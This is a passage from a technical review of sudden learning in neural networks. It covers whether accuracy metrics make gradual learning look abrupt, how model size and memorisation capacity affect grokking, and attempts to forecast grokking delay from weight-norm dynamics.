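Repetition can also help much larger models. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on worked solutions to problems. With the same number of updates, 128 passes over 400 solutions gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than one pass over 51,200. This may be a different effect, because part of the gain came from learning to finish answers. The model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after a single pass, compared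 with 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set. Kopiczko and colleagues do not settle the cause. Liu and colleagues don't expect to see the effect directly in much of the ordinary text used to train language models, because it already contains many near-duplicates.

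## Whether accuracy makes gradual learning look sudden

Most of the learning times in the earlier sections mark when accuracy passed a threshold. A nearly right answer counts as wrong, so accuracy can stay flat while a network improves and then rise steeply even though the pace of learning hasn't changed. "Sudden" learning can mean that accuracy jumps, that a continuous measure such as the loss changes abruptly, or that the mechanism inside the network forms abruptly. Researchers often take evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

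### Getting every digit right

The argument became well known through a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

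If a model gets each digit right with probability q, and its errors on different digits are independent, it gets a whole k-digit answer right with probability q^k.

| Chance of getting each digit right (q) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one-digit answers (k = 1) | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on four-digit answers (k = 4) | 6% | 13% | 24% | 41% | 66% | 81% |

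Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 7 percentage points to the four-digit score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 25. With ten-digit answers, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 60% over the same range of q.

Small tests and gaps between model sizes make the jump look even sharper. At q = 0.2, four-digit accuracy is 0.16%, so a model will most likely score zero on a 100-question test. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had only four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and with so few points a smooth curve can easily look like a step.

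They gave these models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of symbols that needed changing to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as q^k implies.

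Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities on a hand-compiled list. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA model family, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also made a family of image-compressing networks that improved smoothly with size appear to jump in ability, by counting an image as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

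This is good evidence that scoring can produce a jump, but it comes from comparing finished models of different sizes, not stages in the training of one model. Schaeffer and colleagues list this among the differences between emergent abilities and grokking. They did not look inside the models, and they say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Halfway there with few right answers

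Billa made the same comparison within training runs, using the small transformers that learned eight tasks at once. Besides accuracy, he recorded the average log-probability that a network gave to each character of the correct answer. He found the step at which this measure was halfway between its initial and final values. Accuracy took 3 to 15 times as many steps to reach 50%.

| Share of the total rise in log-probability | Typical accuracy at that point |
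|---|---|
| 25% | 0–10% |
| 50% | 0–15% |
| 75% | 30–65% |
| 90% | 50–90% |

Those who think the jump is an artefact can cite this result, because the networks were improving long before the improvement showed up in accuracy. The result can also be used to argue that the jump is real, since a network can be halfway by log-probability and still be unable to do the task. Billa takes the second view and therefore dates learning by accuracy.

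Because the midpoint is measured in log-probability, a network can reach it while still giving the correct character a low probability. Billa's networks choose among 41 symbols, so an even guess gives each a probability of 1/41, which has a logarithm of −3.7. If training ends with a log-probability near zero, the midpoint is about −1.86, or a typical probability of 16% per character. A network that has learned only that answers consist of digits, and guesses evenly among them, is already 38% of the way from −3.7 to zero. Some of the early rise may therefore come from learning the format of answers.

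Billa's figures also suggest that q^k doesn't fully explain the jumps. To get half of all answers completely right, a network needs a per-digit accuracy of about 79% for three digits and 92% for eight. If per-digit accuracy rose slowly, a model should reach that threshold clearly later when copying eight digits than when copying three, but the smallest model reached it at step 700 for eight digits and step 800 for three. For five digits, its accuracy on whole answers went from below 0.5% at step 600 to at least 50% at step 700. If errors are independent, per-digit accuracy rose from under 35% to at least 87% in those 100 steps. The errors may well not be independent, since one mechanism could copy every position, but then q^k describes the task poorly.

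### Does the argument apply to grokking?

In modular addition the answer is one token, so k = 1 and no exponent exaggerates the improvement. Accuracy still involves a threshold, because the model's answer counts as correct only if the right token has the highest score.

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) describes a case in which a threshold is enough to make gradual learning look sudden. The model learns a weighted sum of random inputs, and a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff, ε. The errors follow a bell curve whose variance is the loss, L, so accuracy is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf gives the share of a bell curve within a given distance of its centre.

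| Loss as a multiple of the cutoff | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8% | 25% | 68% | 95% | 99.8% |

Late in training, the training loss and held-out loss shrink at about the same exponential rate, but the held-out loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)², where r is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples and is less than 1. With r = 0.9, the factor is about 380. The held-out loss therefore reaches the cutoff much later than the training loss, although nothing special happens to the model at that moment. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in this model is an artefact of how they define accuracy. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) suggests that a similar threshold could explain why accuracy curves are generally S-shaped, for both training and held-out data.

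A threshold could also produce an S-shaped curve in modular addition. Take 113 possible answers whose scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that training steadily adds to the score of the right answer:

| Added to the right answer's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1% | 8% | 31% | 66% | 91% | 99% |
| Loss | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

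Accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but the loss falls from the beginning. If grokking were only a threshold effect, held-out loss should therefore fall steadily while accuracy is still low.

Published loss curves for modular arithmetic look quite different. In the million-step run of Power and colleagues, held-out loss rose for about the first 100,000 steps before its late descent. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, it stayed high and then fell steeply at about the time accuracy rose. Because loss is continuous and the answer is a single token, neither the threshold nor the power explains this jump. Levi and colleagues themselves note that accuracy is not simply a function of the loss in most networks.

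Loss can also mislead. If the right answer's score is 5 points below a wrong answer's, doubling every score raises the loss from about 5 to about 10 without changing the network's answer. A rising held-out loss therefore doesn't rule out progress towards the general solution.

A logarithmic axis can also make learning look more sudden. Power and colleagues plotted their run against the logarithm of the step number, which gives steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 the same width as steps 100 to 1,000. Most of the rise in accuracy came between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, which made up nine tenths of the run. On a linear axis, this well-known jump would look like a short plateau followed by a long climb. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the loss falls steeply even on a linear axis, since the fall took little more than half as long as the flat stretch before it.

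### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Several later studies used continuous measures to look for jumps in language models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the general training loss fell below a certain level. This jump remained even with the Brier score, which had removed the jumps in LaMDA.

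*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. Unrelated measures are unlikely to all produce the same artefact at once. However, word length and vocabulary describe a model's text, so they are only indirect evidence of what changed inside the model.

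Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both sides. They trained small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit additions. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but someone looking at only one run per size could see a jump when the results moved from one cluster to the other.

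To check whether exact matching had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the clusters remained. This loss is continuous, but one bad digit can still determine the result, much as with exact matching. Their second test avoided that problem by using the average log-likelihood. They randomly reinitialized the final attention layer and output layer of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained it with 80 seeds on a mixture that included 10% MMLU data. The results again formed two clusters. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the result is better evidence for a discrete skill than for a sudden gain in knowledge.

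In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

### Sudden outputs from gradual mechanisms

Even a sudden change in the loss doesn't show that the mechanism behind it formed abruptly. The clearest example is Gopalani and Hu's moving-sum task, where they scored each number in the output separately. One wrong number did not make the whole answer count as wrong, so the power of k did not affect the score, yet accuracy and loss both changed suddenly. The share of attention on the correct inputs, which had begun to grow during the plateau, rose more gradually, from near zero to nearly 80%.

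The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues also suggest that learning is gradual in grokking, although the internal change sped up near the end. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences, and their largely additive contributions together produced a sharp change in performance. A mechanism can also have both gradual and abrupt stages. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a network may learn several components gradually and then combine them into a new circuit, while a pass-or-fail test detects only the last step.

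| Setting | Score | Continuous measure of the output | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic, across model sizes | jumps | smooth | not examined |
| Linear estimators | jumps | smooth | smooth |
| Billa's tasks | often jumps | halfway much earlier | not identified |
| 40-digit addition, across seeds | two clusters | two clusters | not examined |
| Moving sum on new examples | jumps | jumps | gradual |
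| Grokking on modular addition | jumps | jumps | gradual, then faster |

A smooth curve can also hide sudden learning. If a network learns 100 skills at evenly spaced moments, each in an instant, its average score rises in what looks like a straight line. Barez and colleagues describe a method, POLCA, for finding such cases by grouping training examples whose losses change in similar ways. This method identified concepts that models learned abruptly, with no visible sudden change in the overall loss. The smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained for GPT-3 are also averages over many questions, so they don't rule out sudden learning of individual skills.

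## How model size changes the timing

A larger network can learn a rule sooner than a smaller one and still show a longer delay, because the delay is the time between memorising the training set and learning the rule. Billa's larger transformers learned to find remainders sooner, but his runs give no delay to compare. Song and Ye measured both times in transformers of many sizes. Among their smaller networks, extra parameters sped up learning the rule but sped up memorising much more, which would explain why a delay appeared as the networks grew.

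### Earlier maps of size and data

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argued that making a network larger has a similar effect to training it for longer. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows or trains. To explain both double descent and grokking, they proposed that networks learn different kinds of patterns at different speeds: rules of thumb that are learned quickly, memorised answers, and patterns that generalise well but are learned more slowly.

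To test the idea, Davies and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, training accuracy became nearly perfect first, and held-out accuracy followed only at larger widths. They called this model-wise grokking. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so the result shows which sizes had generalised by then and supports the claim that larger networks learn the rule sooner. It gives little information about the delay between memorising and generalising, and the medium-sized networks that had only memorised might have generalised with more training.

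Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied the amount of data as well. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with 11 seeds per setting. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 training questions for near-perfect held-out accuracy, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000. Larger networks could also memorise more random labels. Combining these two trends with the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues gave four zones:

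| Amount of training data | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than the network can memorise | memorises part of it, then training and held-out accuracy rise together | width 8, 3,000 questions |
| Little enough to memorise, but below the critical size | only memorises | width 32, 2,600 questions |
| Close to the critical size | generalises late and partially | width 32, 3,000 questions |
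| Above the critical size, but still little enough to memorise | groks | width 64, 3,000 questions |

A larger network can do worse than a smaller one. With 2,600 questions, held-out accuracy rose with width at first, fell to zero for widths of about 24 to 40, and then rose again. With 4,000 or more questions, it improved steadily with width. The weight norm rose in the narrow networks that generalised because they couldn't memorise everything, and fell in the wider networks that grokked.

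In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed the addition questions with subtraction questions that had random answers. A network then had to be about 1,570 times as large before it generalised on addition. They suggest that it needed enough capacity to store the random answers and still learn the rule. The 1,570 figure is rough because it comes from the best of three runs at each size.

### How much a network can store

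If capacity were all that mattered, a network should begin to grok as soon as it is large enough to memorise its training set. To test this, Song and Ye adapted a way of measuring capacity that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How much do language models memorize?*

The method trains networks on random labels, which follow no rule, so a network can only get them right by storing them. With V symbols to choose from, specifying one label takes log₂ V bits, or 6.63 bits for the 99 symbols used with p = 97. If a trained network gives the right label a probability of one half, specifying that label takes only one more bit, so the network has stored the other 5.63. Over a whole training set, the total is

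stored bits = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ q),

where q is the probability that the network gives to each right label.

Song and Ye trained networks of six widths on eight random datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples, with two seeds each. They took the largest amount of information stored at each width, and this maximum grew by about 0.785 bits per added parameter.

Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, more than four times what Song and Ye measured. The figure evidently depends on how a network is trained. Song and Ye used dropout and strong weight decay, which both hinder memorising, and their networks had to learn only one label per example. The networks they used for this measurement were also small, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, far fewer than the networks that grokked.

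For p = 97, half of the division table is 4,656 questions. At 6.63 bits each, they contain about 30,900 bits, which about 39,300 parameters could store. Song and Ye found that some networks well above this kind of threshold generalised with no delay. These networks were large enough to memorise their training set but learned the rule at least as quickly.

Morris and colleagues also write that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity is full. Their language models start to generalise when the data no longer fits, which is different from a delay after full memorisation, because a model can only memorise all the data if it fits.

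### Comparing two learning times

Song and Ye propose that grokking starts at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. They measured the two times separately:

- **Memorisation time** is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on a random-label dataset with the same number of examples as the real training set. Using the real questions would mix memorising with learning the rule.
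- **Generalisation time** is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% held-out accuracy on modular division.

The networks were two-layer transformers with one attention head, and only their width varied. Song and Ye trained them with AdamW at the usual learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, for up to 5,000 epochs. The main comparison covers the ten primes from 97 to 139, using half the table as training data and ten seeds per setting.

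The smallest networks underfitted, failing on both training and held-out questions within the time allowed. Medium-sized networks generalised immediately. Larger ones memorised the training questions first and generalised later.

Two fitted formulas summarise the times, in epochs:

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

memorisation time = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Here P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the network's capacity that the training set would fill. Doubling the size cuts the generalisation time by slightly more than half. It also halves f, which can shorten memorisation far more because f is in the exponent. For p = 97, the formulas give:

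| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 39% | 290 | 1,300 | immediate generalisation |
| 150,000 | 26% | 180 | 170 | about equal |
| 200,000 | 20% | 130 | 60 | grokking |

Doubling the network from 100,000 to 200,000 parameters makes it generalise about twice as fast and memorise about twenty times as fast, in about 60 epochs instead of 1,300. Only the larger network should grok. A second memorisation formula, which Song and Ye fitted to a wider range of sizes, gives about 110 epochs for the larger network and 950 for the smaller one, which still implies that only the larger network should grok.

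The real networks began to grok earlier than this. At p = 97, a network of about 104,000 parameters already had a delay in all ten seeds, though the shortest was two epochs, or about 20 steps. The delays grew with size. At p = 139, the shortest delay among ten seeds was one or two epochs at just over 300,000 parameters and about ten epochs at 1.7 million. These are much shorter than the delays of tens of thousands of steps that made grokking famous.

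Song and Ye suggest that memorisation slows down exponentially because examples interfere with each other. If keeping one stored answer intact blocks c of the P independent directions in which the weights could move, a useful update keeps a share 1 − c/P of its strength, measured by squared size. After n stored answers, the share is (1 − c/P)^n, or roughly e^(−nc/P), so progress takes about e^(nc/P) times as long. Setting c to the number of wrong labels gives exponents close to the fitted ones, but Song and Ye chose that value after seeing the data.

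The value of 0.785 bits per parameter matters only for determining whether a network has room to memorise. It does not affect the predicted times, because any other value would rescale f and the fitted exponent would change to compensate.

### Where the formulas stop working

Both formulas are less reliable outside the range of sizes used to fit them. Song and Ye left out runs that did not finish within 5,000 epochs, which makes the average times too short for small networks. When they allowed 30,000 epochs at p = 113, two networks with a training set filling 49% of capacity took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to memorise it, while the formula gives about 5,500. At 56% of capacity, the formula gives about 17,000 epochs, but neither network had finished by epoch 30,000.

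Larger networks generalise sooner, but the trend seems to flatten as size increases, with most of the gain coming at the small end. Song and Ye traced single runs at p = 113 with widths from 64 to 512, or roughly 146,000 to 8.5 million parameters. The time to generalise fell unevenly over this range, by only about 22% according to the fitted trend, whereas the formula would have predicted a roughly ninetyfold fall.

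Memorisation and generalisation are hard to separate because they can overlap, as one of these runs shows. In a network of about 554,000 parameters, training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and held-out accuracy at epoch 95. By epoch 40, the waves that dominated the finished network already had twice the share of the spectrum that an equal split would give them. For division, these waves follow the order of the powers, as described earlier for multiplication. The general solution was therefore beginning to form before memorisation had finished, which fits the view of Nanda and colleagues. This means the measured generalisation time includes any help or hindrance from memorising at the same time, a limitation that Song and Ye acknowledge.

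### How well the crossing point predicts grokking

For each of the ten primes, Song and Ye compared the model size at which the two measured times cross with the smallest size at which all ten seeds had a delay. The crossing sizes put the primes in almost the right order (rank correlation 0.988), but they were too large, typically by about 48%.

A high correlation is unsurprising because both sizes increase with the modulus p. More informatively, the crossing point predicted where grokking starts better than either the modulus alone or the capacity needed to store the training set. The size at which grokking began grew roughly as p^3.1, while the number of bits in the training set grows only as about p^2.2. This is good evidence that capacity alone doesn't determine where grokking starts.

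Ten primes in a narrow range are still a small sample. The test is also not an independent forecast, since the generalisation times and the delays come from the same held-out accuracy curves. Song and Ye therefore repeated the comparison with other settings and tasks, using four or five seeds:

| What varied | Cases with both sizes identified | Rank correlation | Predicted size ÷ observed size (median) |
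|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Training fraction | 14 of 25 | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| Size of starting weights | 5 of 15 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Depth | 2 of 25 | – | – |
| Addition only | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| Multiplication only | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 2.5 |

Where the crossing point exists, it usually ranks the cases well, but the error varies too much for one correction factor to work everywhere. Too few cases were usable to draw conclusions about depth or starting weights. In the weight-decay runs, adding the crossing point did not detectably improve a model that already included the modulus and the weight decay.

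The way training accuracy was scored may have hidden a delay in some of the networks that seemed to generalise immediately. Song and Ye scored training answers during each epoch with dropout on, but scored held-out answers after the epoch with dropout off, which makes memorisation look slower. On random labels, scoring the training answers without dropout shortened the measured memorisation time by a factor of 2 to 14, with the largest effect in narrow networks.

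The weight-decay runs are also relevant to the delay law. At p = 113, generalisation time was roughly proportional to λ^(−0.51), so a tenfold increase in weight decay shortened it only about threefold, rather than tenfold. Song and Ye suspect that this weaker dependence comes from normalisation, which their transformers use throughout. In a simpler network for modular subtraction, the exponent was −0.94 without normalisation and −0.45 with full normalisation. This fits Truong and colleagues' earlier finding that the weight norm affects timing much less in networks with layer normalisation.

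### Is there a modulus beyond which no size groks?

As the modulus p grows, there are more bits to memorise and the fitted generalisation time falls slightly. The range of model sizes in which memorisation comes before generalisation therefore narrows, and according to the formulas it disappears at about p = 168.

The limit follows from comparing the logarithms of the two times. For a given modulus, f is inversely proportional to P, so the logarithm of memorisation time divided by generalisation time equals 15.5f − 1.11 ln f plus a constant. This is smallest when f = 1.11/15.5, or about 0.072, which is the size most favourable to grokking. If memorising isn't faster there, it isn't faster at any size. The formulas give these times at the most favourable size:

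| Modulus | Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 550,000 | 9 | 44 |
| 139 | 1.2 million | 9 | 15 |
| 168 | 1.8 million | 9 | 9 |
| 199 | 2.7 million | 9 | 5 |

The prediction is fragile because Song and Ye fitted the formulas to networks whose training set would fill at least 22% of capacity, while the limit depends on what happens at 7%. Their other memorisation formula does cover networks that large, but it would put the limit near p = 117, even though they saw grokking at every prime they tested up to 139. Their reported uncertainty range, 149 to 193, reflects only which of the ten primes go into the fit.

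Tests on larger primes broadly agreed with the prediction. The range of model sizes with a delay in every seed narrowed, and Song and Ye found no such size at p = 193, 197 or 199. They found five such sizes at primes beyond the predicted limit: three at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191. When they measured the two learning times directly, the curves still crossed at 173 and at every larger prime they tested up to 197, although the formulas give no crossing at these primes. The match at the largest primes may therefore depend partly on how grokking is defined.

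Under that definition, a single seed without a delay rules out grokking at that size. At p = 197, eight of ten networks with 3.3 million parameters had a delay of one or two epochs, but the other two had none, so this size did not count as grokking. At p = 149, networks with about 32 million parameters had an average delay of 36 epochs over five seeds, but this size did not count either because the shortest delay was zero. More seeds make the criterion stricter. Using five seeds instead of ten changed the classification of 76 of the 1,736 combinations of size and modulus.

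Changing the training fraction is a more direct test. Fewer training questions are quicker to memorise, so grokking should return at a large modulus if the network trains on a smaller share of the table. It did return at p = 197, in runs with five seeds per model size. Grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. The modulus therefore sets no fixed limit on grokking, which depends instead on how quickly a network can memorise the training set compared with learning the rule. This may also be why Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalised immediately at p = 401 when it had enough data.

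### Accuracy can arrive before the mechanism

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) found a gap that ordinary accuracy does not show. Each transformer was given a three-symbol example followed by two new symbols, and had to continue the pattern. After "k q k m r" the answer is m, because the example ends by repeating its first symbol. After "k q q m r" the answer is r, because the example ends by repeating its second.

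A network could solve this by representing the abstract rule or by using statistical regularities in the symbols. To distinguish the two, Li and Webb took the network's internal activity at the third symbol and replaced the average pattern for one rule with the average pattern for the other. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the network then gives the other rule's answer. A high flip rate shows that the network uses a representation of the rule that works for any symbols.

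They compared two sizes on a vocabulary of 50 symbols:

| | 0.53 million parameters | 85.9 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 95% accuracy | later | much earlier |
| Flip rate at that point | 96% | 0% |
| When the flip rate rises | together with accuracy | about 6.5 times later |

The larger model became accurate sooner but formed the symbolic mechanism well after that. Li and Webb think the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution and learned the symbolic one directly. This resembles the immediate generalisation of Song and Ye's medium-sized networks, but here the larger model's first solution already worked on new questions, so the delay was between two solutions that both generalise, at least to questions like those in training.

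The two models differed in depth as well as width, so it isn't clear which mattered. The gap also depended on vocabulary size. With 500 symbols or more, the mechanism formed at about the same time as accuracy rose, even in the large model. A model with a flip rate of zero may still have represented the rule in a form that the intervention missed.

### The smallest depth that works on new tasks

Size can also limit which solutions are possible. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to compute ax + by modulo 29 without giving them a and b. The models had to infer the rule from up to 32 worked examples in their input. They were trained on some pairs of a and b and tested on new ones.

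This required at least two transformer blocks and about 256 or more different training tasks. With two blocks, a network mostly relied on finding an example whose x and y were in the same ratio as those in the question. If the input shows that x = 2 and y = 3 give 7, then x = 4 and y = 6 must give 14. With four blocks, it could also add several examples together, which works for many more questions and gave nearly perfect accuracy.

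As the number of training tasks increased, six-block networks went from memorising to answering new questions on familiar tasks, and then to handling new tasks. The two-block network skipped the middle stage, which He and colleagues attribute to its low capacity.

More capacity also had a drawback. With 256 training tasks, the six-block network learned to handle new tasks, then lost much of that ability as training continued. He et al. think that memorising circuits were suppressed at first but eventually became dominant. Recording only when a network like this generalised would leave out the later decline.

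## How well the moment of a jump can be predicted

Most of the results so far are averages over several runs. Forecasting a jump means predicting whether and when one particular run will jump, and runs with identical settings can differ greatly.

### How much depends on chance

The time of memorisation does not help predict when Mehendale and Chopra's transformers jumped. All of them had memorised the training data by step 250, but they jumped anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000, and some did not jump at all. Even the best single guess, about 11,700 steps, would be off by a factor of 1.8 for the earliest and latest jumps.

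The timing varies far less in other networks. Mehendale and Chopra also trained MLPs on addition modulo 97 with squared error, which took 12,633 steps on average with a standard deviation of only 297, or 2%. With cross-entropy and higher learning rates, the standard deviation was 9 to 10% of the average. A forecast with a 5% error would therefore be excellent for the transformers but poor for the first group of MLPs, where predicting the average of earlier runs is more accurate.

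Chance can also decide whether a network generalises at all. Ootani therefore reports the share of seeds that succeed. His transformer of about 12,000 weights had first trained on English text, and he then trained it on 80% of the addition table modulo 10:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seeds that generalised | 20% | 27% | 90% | 0% |

In one set of ten runs at weight decay 0.1, all ten jumped, the earliest at about epoch 320 and the latest at about epoch 760. Training accuracy was only slightly ahead of held-out accuracy during the rise, so the runs differed mainly in when they learned the task, not in how long they took to generalise after memorising.

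The amount of data matters in the same way. For ab + cd modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible questions, none of ten seeds generalised when trained on about 8% of the questions, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. It is easy to predict whether a run will succeed at 8% or 30%, but close to a coin toss at 20%. These odds are rough because, with only ten seeds, Ootani puts the uncertainty at 15 to 30 percentage points either way.

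Some of this variation cannot be predicted from any measurement made at the start. When Ootani ran the same 100 seeds on a CPU and a GPU, 19 of them had different outcomes, although the totals were almost equal (86 and 85 successes). The two runs of each seed differed only in rounding, as in his comparison of processor threads.

### Forecasts from the delay law

In March 2026, Truong and colleagues turned their delay law, which treats the delay as the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights, into a forecast for a run in progress. It has three inputs:

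- the squared weight norm when training accuracy reaches 99%, V_mem
- the rate at which the squared norm then shrinks, γ
- the level at which it will settle, V_post

They suggest estimating γ and V_post by fitting an exponential curve to the squared norm over the next 50 to 100 steps. The forecast delay is ln(V_mem / V_post) / γ, and they recommend training for 1.5 times that long before giving up.

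The forecast had an average error of 34.6% on 60 runs of addition modulo 97 that differed only in their seeds. It was too long in 57 of them, though never more than twice the real delay. Since nearly all the errors were in the same direction, a constant correction would remove much of the error.

The cruder method of always predicting the average delay of earlier runs would have done better on this test. The real delays varied by about 19% between seeds, so if they followed a bell curve, these predictions would have been off by about 15%. The formula should be most useful for settings that nobody has tried yet, but all 60 runs shared one setting.

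The final norm is also hard to estimate so early. At the rate Truong and colleagues measured, the squared norm covers only about 13% of the distance to its final level in 100 steps, so the fit must extrapolate the other 87%. The forecast also assumes that the run will generalise. To check this, they advise stopping the run or raising the weight decay if V_mem is less than twice V_post. In their own runs at weight decay 2, V_mem and V_post were nearly equal, yet three of the ten networks eventually generalised.

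In May, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, replaced the final norm with a threshold, V⋆, that the squared norm has to cross before the network generalises:

delay = ln(V_mem / V⋆) / (2κηλ)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and κ corrects for the difference between the real rate of shrinking under AdamW and the rate from weight decay alone. Runs at a single setting gave κ = 0.252 and V⋆ = 2,501, and all the predictions use these values. At that setting the norm at memorisation was about 109, so V_mem was about 11,900. With ηλ = 0.001, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

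| Runs predicted | Number of runs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same network and modulus, other learning rates and weight decays | 26 | 17.7% |
| The same, plus MLPs | 34 | 18.0% |
| The same, plus other moduli | 46 | 23.3% |

Seeds at a single setting differ by about 20%, so a formula that doesn't distinguish between seeds could hardly improve on the first row. The delays in that row also covered a 41-fold range, which makes this a much harder test than the one in March. But V_mem enters only through a logarithm, so most of that range must come from the learning rate and weight decay, which the experimenter chooses. The result therefore supports the dependence on 1/(ηλ) well, but the norm threshold less well. The errors were largest at p = 53, where they averaged 67%.

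The March forecast can be made from the current run alone, about 100 steps after the network memorises its training data. The May forecast needs only one measurement from the current run, but it also needs κ and V⋆ from earlier runs that generalised, preferably in a similar network. Truong and colleagues found κ to be about 0.24 for one-layer transformers and 0.21 for MLPs, but 0.37 and 0.18 for two designs of two-layer transformer. Using the value from one two-layer design for the other would make the forecast wrong by a factor of two.

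The constant κ depends partly on how they measured the shrinking. In March they concluded that AdamW shrinks the weights faster than weight decay alone, but in May they concluded that it shrinks them about four times more slowly. The May fit ignores the level at which the norm settles, and they acknowledge that this makes the shrinking look slower. The dependence on method does little harm to a forecast if κ is measured the same way each time, but it means that κ is not a basic property of AdamW.

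### Stopping the weights from shrinking

Truong and colleagues also tested whether shrinking weights cause the jump. They intervened after memorisation, with three seeds for each change:

| Change after memorisation | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 |
| Multiply all weights by 0.9 once | 3 of 3 |
| Hold the norm fixed | 0 of 3 |
| Remove weight decay | 0 of 3 |

In this setup, networks generalised within the time allowed only if weight decay continued after memorisation. Those with a fixed norm may just have needed more time. Their norm stayed near 109, while the threshold V⋆ corresponds to a norm of about 50. In the June experiments that held the norm at chosen values, a one-layer transformer needed almost 100,000 steps to generalise at only 1.2 times its critical norm.

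The single rescaling is a more direct test of the formula. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 cuts the squared norm by 19%, which should shorten the delay by about 420 steps. The median delay instead rose by 80 steps, and the predicted change lies just outside the 95% confidence interval of −353 to +419. Three seeds are too few to be conclusive, but the result counts against a theory in which the network only has to reach a certain norm.

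Truong and colleagues suggest that the weights must also change direction. They measured the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorisation. In the networks that generalised, the weights had turned by about 47° when generalisation occurred, while in the six that failed, they had stopped at around 12°. The formula for the delay does not include this second condition.

### Early oscillations in the loss

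In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to judge whether a run is worth continuing from the first 400 steps of its training loss. They removed the slow trend from the loss curve and took the variance of what remained, which measures how strongly the loss oscillates.

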